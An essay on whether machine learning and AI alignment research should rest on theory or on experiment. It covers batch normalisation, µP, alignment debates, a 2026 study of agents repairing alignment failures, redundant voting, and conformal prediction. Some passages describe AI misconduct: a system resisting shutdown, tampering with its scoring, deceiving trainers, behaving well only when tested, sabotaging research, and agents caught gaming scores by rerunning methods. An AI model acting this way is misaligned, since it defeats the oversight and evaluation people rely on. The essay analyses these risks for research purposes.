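Some evidence supports LeCun's history. Breiman reports that a neural network built for the purpose could read handwritten ZIP code digits with an error rate of 5.1%, and a neural network ranked first on LeCun's own 1999 leaderboard. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, cite a later comparison of language models in which LSTMs, a neural-network design little changed since 1997, beat a series of supposedly better designs once researchers tuned them properly. At least one design from the period was therefore better than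 many researchers believed twenty years later.

Provable guarantees were also part of the appeal of support vector machines. Training one is a *convex* problem, so if no small change can improve a solution, it is the best one overall. Training a neural network comes with no such guarantee.

But support vector machines also scored well. Breiman, who cared more about predictive accuracy than about proofs, wrote in 2001 that they were more accurate than neural networks and were starting to replace them. On the same ZIP code digits, a support vector machine had an error rate of 4.1%. It misclassified about 20 fewer of the 2,007 digits than the neural network did, a difference that could be due to chance, and Efron's warning about unequal tuning also applies. Still, when two methods had similar scores, there was good reason to choose the one whose training was sure to succeed.

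Neural networks' clear advantage appeared on much larger datasets. The ZIP code collection has 7,291 training images, and the largest training set in Breiman's comparison of single trees and forests has 43,500 examples. ImageNet, on which AlexNet won in 2012, has more than a million. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two graphics processors, and processors of that speed did not exist in the 1990s. Even in 2012, Lipton and Steinhardt write, the experiments required so much computation that it was perhaps not worth waiting to find out which of the network's new techniques mattered. Several of those techniques later turned out to be unnecessary.

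Missing know-how was a third cause. Lipton and Steinhardt attribute part of deep learning's success to careful experiments, published between 2009 and 2012, on questions such as which simple functions to use inside a network. Much of that work did not need ImageNet, so a field with more interest in neural networks might have done it earlier. LeCun's defenders could also argue that more interest would have produced large datasets sooner. Neither claim can be tested. The preference for provable methods probably delayed the know-how, but the lack of data and computing power is enough to explain why a neural network of the 1990s could not have done what AlexNet did.

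### Batch normalisation and its first explanation

Batch normalisation is one of the field's great practical successes, and for years researchers accepted an explanation of why it works that nobody had properly tested. Networks usually train on small groups of examples called batches. For each number inside the network, batch normalisation takes the values across the batch, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. The values 2, 4, 6 and 8 become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If an earlier layer changes so that all four values double, the normalised values stay the same. The network then rescales and shifts the normalised values by amounts it learns in training.

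Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015. They argued that each layer of a network has to keep adapting because the layers before it keep changing its inputs, an effect they called *internal covariate shift*, and that the technique helps by keeping those inputs stable. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that the original paper never defined how to measure the shift, and that later papers still repeated the explanation as fact.

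Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalisation helps by stabilising the inputs to later layers. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and added random noise straight after the normalisation step, changing the noise's average and spread at every training step. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without batch normalisation. If stability were the reason for the benefit, the noisy network should have lost that benefit, but it trained almost as well as the network with ordinary batch normalisation and much better than the one with none.

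The average and spread of the inputs may still be the wrong things to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues tried a second definition, based on the *gradient*, which gives the direction in which training adjusts a layer's parameters. They calculated each layer's gradient before and after updating the layers below it. A large difference means the layer was adjusting to conditions that no longer held. Networks with batch normalisation showed as much of this shift as networks without it, and often more, even though they trained better.

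They proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the gradient change more gradually, so training can take larger steps. Training moves the parameters a short distance along the gradient and then recalculates the gradient. If it changes abruptly over that distance, a large step can make the model worse. They found that early in training, the gradient varied nearly 100 times as much along a step in networks without batch normalisation as in networks with it. They also proved a version of the effect under certain conditions. Other normalisation methods that do not stabilise the inputs had a similar smoothing effect and improved training about as much.

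Smoothing may not be the whole explanation either. The survey *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) describes the smoothing effect as holding in certain situations. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that part of the benefit comes from separating the length of a set of weights from its direction, so that training can adjust each independently.

This case supports LeCun's position, since batch normalisation worked from the start and engineers lost little by using it without a correct theory. But it also supports Rahimi and Recht, who wrote in the text of their talk that the technique worked very well and that nobody understood it. The noise test is the sort of simple experiment they asked for. It needed no new mathematics, and anyone with a small image network could have run it in 2015.

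### Maximal update parametrisation

The other case began with theory. Before training a network, engineers have to choose settings called *hyperparameters*. The most important is usually the *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The only sure way to find a good value is to train the network several times with different values, which costs too much for a model with billions of parameters. Engineers would like to find the best settings on a small model and copy them to the large one.

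A learning rate tuned on a small network doesn't reliably work on a larger one when both are set up in the usual way. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues trained simple networks on CIFAR-10 and varied their *width*, the number of units in each layer. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between a width of 256 and a width of 8,192. When they used the narrowest network's best rate on the widest one, it performed very badly or failed to train.

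A sum of random numbers shows the cause. If each number is either 1 or −1, a sum of 100 of them is typically about 10 in size, and a sum of 10,000 is typically about 100. Suppose an engineer wants to multiply the sum by some constant so that the result is typically about 2. The right constant is 0.2 for 100 numbers and 0.02 for 10,000. Someone who copies 0.2 from the small case to the large one gets a result of about 20. But if the engineer writes the constant as

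constant = α / √n

where n is how many numbers there are, the best α is 2 in both cases and can safely be copied.

A neural network has several such constants, and they scale differently with width. In a simple two-layer network, the first training step adds a multiple of the input layer's weights to the output layer's weights. The network's output then contains a sum of the squares of n weights, where n is the width, so this sum grows in proportion to n. At width 8,192 it is 32 times as large as at width 256, so the same learning rate has a far larger effect. *Maximal update parametrisation* (µP) corrects this by dividing the output layer's learning rate by the width, and makes similar corrections to other learning rates and starting weights. Yang and Hu had derived these rules in 2021 by working out what happens to a network as its width grows towards infinity.

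The resulting method is to set up the large model with µP, tune a small version of it, and copy the settings to the large one. Yang and colleagues tuned a 13-million-parameter model and copied its settings to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters. The resulting model beat the published results for BERT-large, and all the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. They also tuned a 40-million-parameter model and copied its settings to a model the size of the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The larger model beat that version's published results, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run.

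The theory behind µP justifies copying settings only between networks of different widths. The evidence that settings also carry over to deeper networks or longer training runs comes from experiments on transformers, the design behind most language models. Settings that control overfitting do not carry over, and a change of data or task may require new tuning. Unlike a generalisation bound, µP does not indicate how often a model will err.

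µP is evidence against the view that theory only explains inventions afterwards. It fits LeCun's steam-engine comparison in one respect, since transformers were already in wide use and the theory improved them. Choosing the right idealisation also mattered. If engineers keep the usual set-up and shrink the learning rate in proportion to width, the mathematics of an infinitely wide network is again well behaved, but such a network cannot learn new features and the best settings do not carry over. Mathematical convenience alone would not have led to a useful tuning method.

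### What reviewers reward

Researchers could publish more experiments like the noise test if reviewers valued them. Lipton and Steinhardt argue that reviewers prefer technical novelty, which gives researchers a reason to present a complicated new method even when the gain came from something routine. In the LSTM comparison, papers had credited new designs with improvements that came from better tuning. An *ablation study*, which removes one component at a time and measures the effect, can expose such errors, but a paper may look more impressive without one.

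Mathematics in a paper can also be for show. A colleague once told Lipton that an early paper of his needed more equations because they convince reviewers. Lipton and Steinhardt call this "mathiness", and their examples include their own papers. The paper that introduced Adam contained a proof that the algorithm would reach a good solution on convex problems, but Adam is mainly used to train neural networks, which is not a convex problem. Other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong. Adam remained popular, so the theorem had contributed little to the case for using it.

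In 2018 Rahimi, D. Sculley and colleagues proposed remedies in a conference paper. According to Live Science, they wanted researchers to test each part of a new algorithm by deleting it, and to run sanity checks on the results. They also recommended breaking accuracy down by type of case, which would reveal, for instance, that a pedestrian detector had improved by day but got worse at night.

These standards take time, and Lipton and Steinhardt concede that a faster, messier process might produce more progress overall. They cite the AlexNet paper as a case where it was probably right not to wait. In most cases, they say, better practice requires only a few days of experiments and more careful writing. They suggest that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. For example, reviewers should not prefer a paper that combines three ideas without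 an ablation study to one that gets the same gain from a single idea and reports that the other two failed.

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, criticises both benchmark work and theory. In his view, a higher score often leaves the reason for the improvement unclear, while theorems about idealised networks rarely predict anything measurable in real ones. Reviewers who expect huge experiments or elaborate proofs also shut out researchers with small budgets. His two categories are rather crude. He lists EfficientNet as benchmark-driven engineering, although Tan and Le also ran a controlled comparison to isolate the effect of their scaling rule.

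He wants papers to start with an idea about how a system works, derive a pattern that real models should show if the idea is right, and then look for that pattern. One of his examples comes from the theory of infinitely wide networks, which predicts that a real network will behave almost like a simple linear model early in training. The theory also predicts that the match will be closer for wider networks and will fade as the network learns new features. Researchers tested this on CIFAR images and found the early match. µP also fits this approach, since its theory predicts that the best learning rate will stay the same as the network gets wider.

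Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledges that researchers can, even unintentionally, design such experiments to confirm an explanation they already favour, and that a public benchmark is harder to manipulate. To guard against this, he recommends that researchers state their prediction explicitly and include cases where the pattern should not appear. His most detailed example, about whether language models keep more closely to a topic as the prompt gets longer, is a hypothetical study, so it cannot show how well these precautions would work on researchers who need a positive result to get published.

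## The same argument in AI alignment research

Researchers in AI *alignment*, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, also disagree about whether to rely on experiments or theory. In the alchemy dispute, a wrong explanation mostly wasted researchers' time. Some alignment researchers think a mistake in their field could do far more harm, because they expect AI systems to outperform people at nearly everything.

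### The case for understanding first

The argument for putting theory before deployment has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody could undo some failures of a very capable AI system, for instance if it gained enough power to stop people from switching it off.
2. Tests on weaker systems, or in artificial conditions, may not reveal those failures in advance.
3. Developers therefore need to understand why such a system will behave well before they deploy it.

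Trial and error suits a photo app because users notice the failures and can repair them. Under the first premise, some AI failures cannot be repaired. Under the second, developers cannot safely make all their mistakes on a weaker system. *AGI Ruin*, an essay that defends this argument, accepts that people might achieve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but says the danger lies in having to succeed on the "first critical try".

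The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a similar case in a 2015 statement of its approach. Its main example is a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, ignoring the capacitors that human engineers rely on. A simulated board without radio waves would never have revealed this possibility. MIRI concludes that extensive testing of smarter-than-human systems is "essential, but not sufficient".

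The example is good evidence against relying on simulations, which contain only what their designers thought relevant. It is weaker evidence against testing in general, because moving the board away from the computer would have exposed the fault. The argument requires an example of a failure that no practical test would reveal beforehand.

### Problems that a bigger computer would not solve

MIRI chose its research topics by asking which problems would remain even if the task were much simpler, for example with unlimited computing power. It uses chess as an analogy. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly by following every possible sequence of moves. No real computer can do that, including Deep Blue, which beat the world champion 46 years later. But Deep Blue's designers used the ideas behind Shannon's solution, and MIRI argues that someone without those ideas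 would not have been ready to write a practical chess program.

Some tasks in artificial intelligence already have a solution of this kind. Suppose a box shows pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. A program with unlimited computing power could treat every possible program as a theory of how the box works, discard the theories that contradict what the box has done so far, and give the answers that the remaining theories predict will score best. The box has to be indestructible, because otherwise the surest way to get a high score may be to open it and change the scoring.

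The task of making as much diamond as possible has no such solution. Without a box to supply a score, the program has to use its own model of the world to estimate how much diamond each plan would produce. In 2015 nobody knew how to write a program whose concept of a carbon atom would still work after the program discovered that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons.

MIRI expected answers to such questions to be useful however the first very capable systems were designed. It pointed out that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church had worked out a theory of computation before anyone built modern computers. A commenter on *Why Theorems*, a blog post defending mathematical work on AI safety, noted, however, that people gambled for millennia before probability theory and ran central banks for centuries before macroeconomics. These examples show that practice can go on for a long time without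 theory, but gamblers and central banks could recover from their mistakes.

### What a theorem would add

*Why Theorems* calls for safety arguments that give very high confidence, still hold when a system becomes more capable or meets conditions unlike its tests, and also apply to any new systems it builds. A test score by itself meets none of these requirements, while a theorem can meet all of them as long as its assumptions remain true.

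Commenters on the post doubted that the assumptions would remain true. One imagined a team that proves its training process will produce a safe system, using equations that treat training as continuous, when real training moves in small jumps. At a point where the path divides, a jump takes the model down the wrong branch, and the proof no longer applies. A contractor could cause the same result by running part of the training schedule in the wrong order. Another commenter thought that working out which theorem to prove would be harder than proving it, a problem the carmaker also has with its pedestrian detector.

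The post's author replied that theorists should begin with weak assumptions, check them against real systems, and build stronger results on the ones that hold. This approach answers much of the objection but makes the guarantee depend partly on experiments. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification and wants the field to try many approaches, but he thinks many papers on it substantially overclaim.

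*Why Theorems* also expected AI to improve gradually, which would give developers more than one try, but it described theory as most valuable if they get only one or a few. A critic argued instead that researchers who fear having only one try should work on getting more. Much of the disagreement about method is therefore about how quickly AI will improve and how much warning developers will get.

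### Below the standard for bridges

Steinhardt (2015), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, made a separate claim that needs neither premise. He asked first whether AI deserves as much engineering care as a bridge, and then whether it deserves more. His answer to the first question was yes, and he thought machine learning lacked the methods to provide even that much. He described four faults in trained models:

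- They are opaque, because nobody can easily trace a prediction through hundreds of thousands of parameters.
- They are monolithic, so engineers cannot change one part without affecting the rest.
- They are fragile. One program that picks out names in text was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% accurate on another that looked similar.
- Engineers understand them poorly and have few practical ways to tell whether a model trained in one situation will work in another.

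Steinhardt expected most machine-learning researchers to agree about these faults, but saw few working on solutions. Epic's original sepsis model shows how much harm such faults can do even in a system that is not superintelligent. But better testing exposed that model's weaknesses, so his first claim supports better engineering of every kind and does not by itself favour theory.

He gave a tentative yes to the second question. A system that learns quickly could gain new abilities too fast for the usual trial and error. He also thought that goals are harder to learn than facts. A system with a false belief will make wrong predictions and can correct itself, but it may never encounter evidence that it has learned the wrong goals. If he is right, a system can become more capable without becoming any better aligned.

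In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), Steinhardt described two ways of thinking about these risks. The "Engineering" approach starts from problems in existing systems that could get worse, while the "Philosophy" approach reasons about very advanced systems.

### Doubts about theory without data

In its main programme, *highly reliable agent design*, MIRI aimed to describe, completely and from first principles, how an ideal system should reason and make decisions. One topic was how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical facts it has no time to work out.

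In 2017 the head of technical AI safety research at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that had funded MIRI, gave this work about a 10% chance of proving very helpful. He agreed that people might lose the ability to intervene in an advanced system, and that some design mistakes would then be catastrophic, but he doubted whether the theory would apply. He had found no case where a complete description of this kind had helped predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. Few AI researchers supported the programme, although some had taken up other problems that MIRI proposed. He thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still favoured funding some of the theory, because few other funders would and his estimate could be wrong.

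Defenders of the programme replied that they hoped for something like probability theory, which engineers use to see when a method will work or fail. They did not expect anyone to prove an advanced system safe in every detail.

A theorist who works before the system exists also has to guess what it will be like, and may study the wrong thing. The comments on MIRI's statement contain an early version of this dispute. MIRI's author pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules until Judea Pearl and others replaced many of the rules with a proper theory of probability. A commenter answered that the theory had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that in most others expert systems had survived until neural networks, which their designers understood much less well, began to replace them.

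*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* concludes that almost all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and that progress in alignment probably will too. Maximal update parametrisation is an exception, but its inventors were studying networks that already existed, and anyone could check their prediction on a small one. Their success supports combining theory with data more than it supports theory that can't be tested for decades.

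The move towards experiments was under way by 2016. Olah's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* called most earlier discussion of the risks hypothetical and speculative, and announced a paper that set out five practical research problems. Some people who take the danger as seriously as MIRI does now expect most of the remaining technical work to be experimental. They also dispute the second premise, arguing that if a lack of theory leaves developers open to surprises, at least some should appear in weaker systems, early enough for researchers to respond. They concede that other failures may appear only once a system is powerful enough to benefit from them.

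By 2026 the behaviour of recent models had reassured some researchers. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. The article argues, however, that some of the biggest problems remain unsolved.

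### Easy problems and important ones

Theorists also criticize experimental work. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) accuses most alignment researchers of choosing problems they can make progress on instead of problems that matter for human survival. He uses the same story LeCun had used against theorists, about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, though the keys were lost elsewhere.

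His main explanation is a selection effect. Suppose two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even if someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves for another field. Bob works on *debate*, in which AI systems argue opposite sides to help a person judge an answer. He produces some small results, so he continues and his funders keep paying. They can easily see that he has results but can hardly measure whether those results make anyone safer. After enough rounds of funding, most of the people left in the field are like Bob.

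Wentworth adds that researchers often glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to begin, and go back to something easier without quite noticing. He wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist because he thinks they are more likely to see how to begin.

The selection effect is plausible, but it does not show that Bob's work is useless. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could be the right ones, but he assumes they are not and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. Selection could also favour a theorist who keeps proving theorems about an idealised system, since theorems are visible results.

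A reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible prioritisation, because work on a problem that nobody can yet solve may achieve nothing. Other defenders of experiments deny that theory has ruled out debate or eliciting latent knowledge. Computer scientists have found fast methods for special cases of problems that appear intractable in general, and alignment researchers may likewise need only a method that works for the systems people build.

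### Research that nobody can check by experiment

Alice and Bob's funders could decide more easily if they could measure each project's value. In a 2025 essay on using AI to do alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can tell whether it is good.

| Kind of research | How people check it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | One clear measurement | Making a model flatter its users less often |
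| Normal science | Experiments, sometimes with mathematical proof | Working out what the parts of a network do |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Describing how a future system might escape control |

In normal science, researchers have to interpret their measurements, but they can derive a prediction from each interpretation and test it. They can also check mathematics by formal methods, which people have done fairly well even without software. Carlsmith considers both kinds of check important to the success of the sciences. Disputes are harder to settle in economics, where researchers often cannot run controlled experiments, and in theoretical physics when the theories make no testable predictions.

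Conceptual research has neither kind of check when people need to judge it. Philosophers and political thinkers have made some progress, but their disagreements last much longer than disagreements in fields with such checks. Some conceptual questions can become testable. Work on models that deceive their trainers was once almost entirely theoretical, but as AI systems improved, researchers could test some of the ideas.

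These differences matter for automation, since developers have to recognise good research before they can train an AI system to produce it. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first. The automated researchers could then run many experiments on ways to judge the conceptual work, such as testing whether debate helps people evaluate arguments. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts will not take a major conceptual advance, though he expects to need conceptual research on the way to a safe superintelligence. The plan also needs a way to handle AI systems that deliberately sabotage their research.

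The case for understanding first is largely conceptual, which helps explain why people who have read the same arguments still disagree about it. Nobody can safely test the first premise, but researchers can test part of the second by checking whether a repair that works on a small model also works on a larger one.

### AI agents that repair smaller models

In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that did this as part of a test of automated research. The researchers gave AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to repair in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the agents tried to raise scores on a set of benchmarks. They never saw the test questions and did not know about a further benchmark that the researchers held back.

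| Failure | Benchmarks the agents worked on | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users' false beliefs | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench |
| Obeying disguised harmful requests | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
| Following instructions planted in data | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent |
| Seeking power | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games |
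| Deception under pressure | MASK | DeceptionBench |
| Claims that a source does not support | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits |
| Social bias | Reference letters, professional biographies, racial stereotypes | Stories about two people |
| Violating privacy | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | PrivaCI-Bench cases on European data law |
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success | Three tests of reward hacking | MACHIAVELLI choices between reward and ethics |
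| Hiding uncertainty | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, calibration test, AbstentionBench | SciQ |

The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a repair achieves:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Fractions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 give a score of 0, so an agent could not make up for failing one benchmark by doing well on the others.

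Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, wrote down each method before testing it, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and shared their results. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvement remained when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Almost all of the repaired models also did better in conversations with Petri, an auditing tool in which another AI system invents new situations to provoke the failure. But agents that worked on a single benchmark did not find repairs that carried over, so the result depends on several benchmarks for the same failure.

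### The comparison with 28 researchers

The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 human researchers. The researchers averaged two and a half years of work in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

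The comparison gives the agents an advantage, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. The human researchers could not see a score and improve their idea, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. With about 200 questions in an average benchmark, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points for one method, and about 15 points for 150 methods at once if they were fixed in advance. Luck therefore probably raised the winning scores. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and computing power, might also have had better ideas.

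In a second comparison, 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction. The agents apparently did not need an expert to suggest a starting point on these tasks.

The repairs may also have reduced the model's other abilities more than the summary of the results suggests. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it clearly lowered the model's score on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. This check ruled out a collapse in ability, but the tests were so small that a method could lower a score by about 11 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them.

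A monitoring system detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent reran the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Failures without a benchmark

The study is good evidence that AI agents can repair a known fault when researchers have several ways to measure it. In Carlsmith's terms, Chen and colleagues turned alignment into "number go up" research by choosing the faults, checking the benchmarks and writing the scoring rule before the agents started. The agents automated the search that followed, but they did not have to discover a new kind of failure or decide whether a benchmark measured the right thing.

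The tests on larger models count slightly against the second premise, since the repairs still worked. But the largest increase in size was less than fivefold, and none of the models could have done irreversible damage. The deception benchmarks measure whether a model under pressure says something it knows to be false. A model that recognised the test and behaved well only during it could get a good score.

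In a further experiment with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. It used about 2,400 training examples to raise the model's score in Petri audits to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. But the agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

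Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs last through extensive further training on other tasks. They warn that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may appear only when a system works on its own for days. If each trial took three days instead of half an hour, five agents working in parallel would need three months to try 150 methods.

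## Adding provable safeguards to an unproven model

Some of the failures that worry alignment researchers have no benchmark yet, and nobody can prove much about the largest networks. Engineers can still leave such a model unchanged and prove something about a part they add. They pick the model by its test scores, then add a vote among several models, a calibrated threshold, a backup controller, a cautious decision rule or a program that checks answers. Each proof depends on a stated condition, and the safeguard can fail when that condition does not hold. Several research gaps in the National Academies' agenda for machine learning in safety-critical systems concern these conditions.

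### Six detectors and one in a billion

The carmaker's detector misses 3% of pedestrians. Suppose the car carries six such detectors, or *channels*, and brakes if any of them reports a pedestrian. It then misses a pedestrian only if all six do. If the channels fail independently, the probability of that is

0.03⁶ ≈ 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is less than one in a billion, so six ordinary models seem to reach the error rate that safety engineers ask for, at least per encounter. The carmaker has to pay for six networks and also accept false alarms. The table assumes that each channel raises a false alarm on 3% of empty scenes, again independently of the others.

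| The car brakes if | Missed pedestrians | False alarms on empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| A single detector reports a pedestrian | 3% | 3% |
| Any of six detectors reports one | 1 in 1.4 billion | 17% |
| At least four of six report one | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 86,000 |

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the channels' misses are independent. If one encounter in 1,000 happens in fog so thick that all six channels miss, the joint miss rate is at least one in 1,000, which is more than a million times the calculated figure, and adding a seventh detector of the same kind would not lower that minimum.

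Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on conventional software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. Twenty-seven students at two American universities wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same case about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. On two of those cases, eight versions failed together.

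The programmers had made the same mistakes independently. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not once a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips but leaves common misconceptions.

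Knight and Leveson had used one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines, so they concluded that voting may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, not that it fails. Some supporters of the method still disputed the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

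### Voting among programs written by AI

N-version programming has stayed rare because it requires paying several teams to write the same program, but AI systems can now write the extra versions cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle containing them.

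Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, which they call the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful. But one very poor program caused more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the average for single programs is 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that program. About 68% of the groups never failed, but those that did averaged about 416 failures each, because at least two members shared a mistake. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, the groups would have averaged about 0.3 failures per million, a reduction of more than a thousandfold rather than the threefold reduction observed.

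*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a broader test of twelve language models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the versions, that figure fell below 30%. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request helped much less than changing the model.

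The carmaker will therefore do better with a camera and a radar than with six networks trained on the same photographs, since fog that hides a pedestrian from a camera may not hide them from a radar. But the carmaker still cannot multiply the two failure rates without evidence that the failures are unrelated, and experiments cannot supply that evidence when failure rates are very low. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider subjective arguments too weak to replace it.

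### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* lets a model give several possible answers when it is unsure, and guarantees how often the right answer is among them. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, explains that the guarantee needs no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. In the usual version, an engineer who wants the set to contain the right label 99% of the time would proceed as follows:

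1. Collect 999 labelled images that played no part in training the model.
2. Give each image a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
3. Sort the scores and take the 990th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new image, calculate the score each label would get if it were correct, and list every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

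Suppose the threshold is 0.95, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 5%. If the model assigns a blurred photograph probabilities of 70% for fox squirrel, 20% for marmot and 6% for mink, the set contains all three labels. For a clear photograph with a probability of 98% for fox squirrel, the set contains only that label.

The proof takes a few lines. Add the new image's score for its correct label to the 999 calibration scores. If all 1,000 images come from the same distribution and their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is among the lowest 990 with probability 99%, and in that case it does not exceed the threshold, so the set includes the correct label. (Ties can only help.) For n calibration images and a permitted miss rate α, the general rule is

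rank of the threshold = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Nothing in the argument requires the model to be good. A poor model simply produces long lists.

Very low miss rates require a great deal of calibration data. With 999 images, the strictest useful target is 0.1%. For one in a billion, the engineer would need almost a billion labelled images, because with fewer the required rank is beyond the last score and the set has to include every label. The true hit rate also depends on which images are in the calibration sample. With 999 images and a 99% target, it typically lies between about 98.7% and 99.3%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that the rate observed in use can fall below the target for this reason. It also proves that the labels common to two 99% sets form a set that contains the correct label at least 98% of the time. This proof adds the two miss rates, so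 it does not require independence, unlike the calculation for six detectors.

### Right on average, wrong where it matters

The 99% is an average over all cases. If 1% of the camera's images contain a pedestrian, a system that always outputs only "no pedestrian" is right 99% of the time and misses every pedestrian. The carmaker can prevent this by calibrating on 999 images with pedestrians, which limits misses to 1% of such images. The misses could still cluster at night, and a separate calibration for night scenes needs another 999 images.

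Engineers cannot extend this to give every individual image its own guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that, for arbitrary continuous distributions, coverage cannot be guaranteed for each individual case unless the prediction sets become uselessly large. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how misleading average coverage can be. A model can have a 90% hit rate while covering every familiar kind of case and failing on every unfamiliar one.

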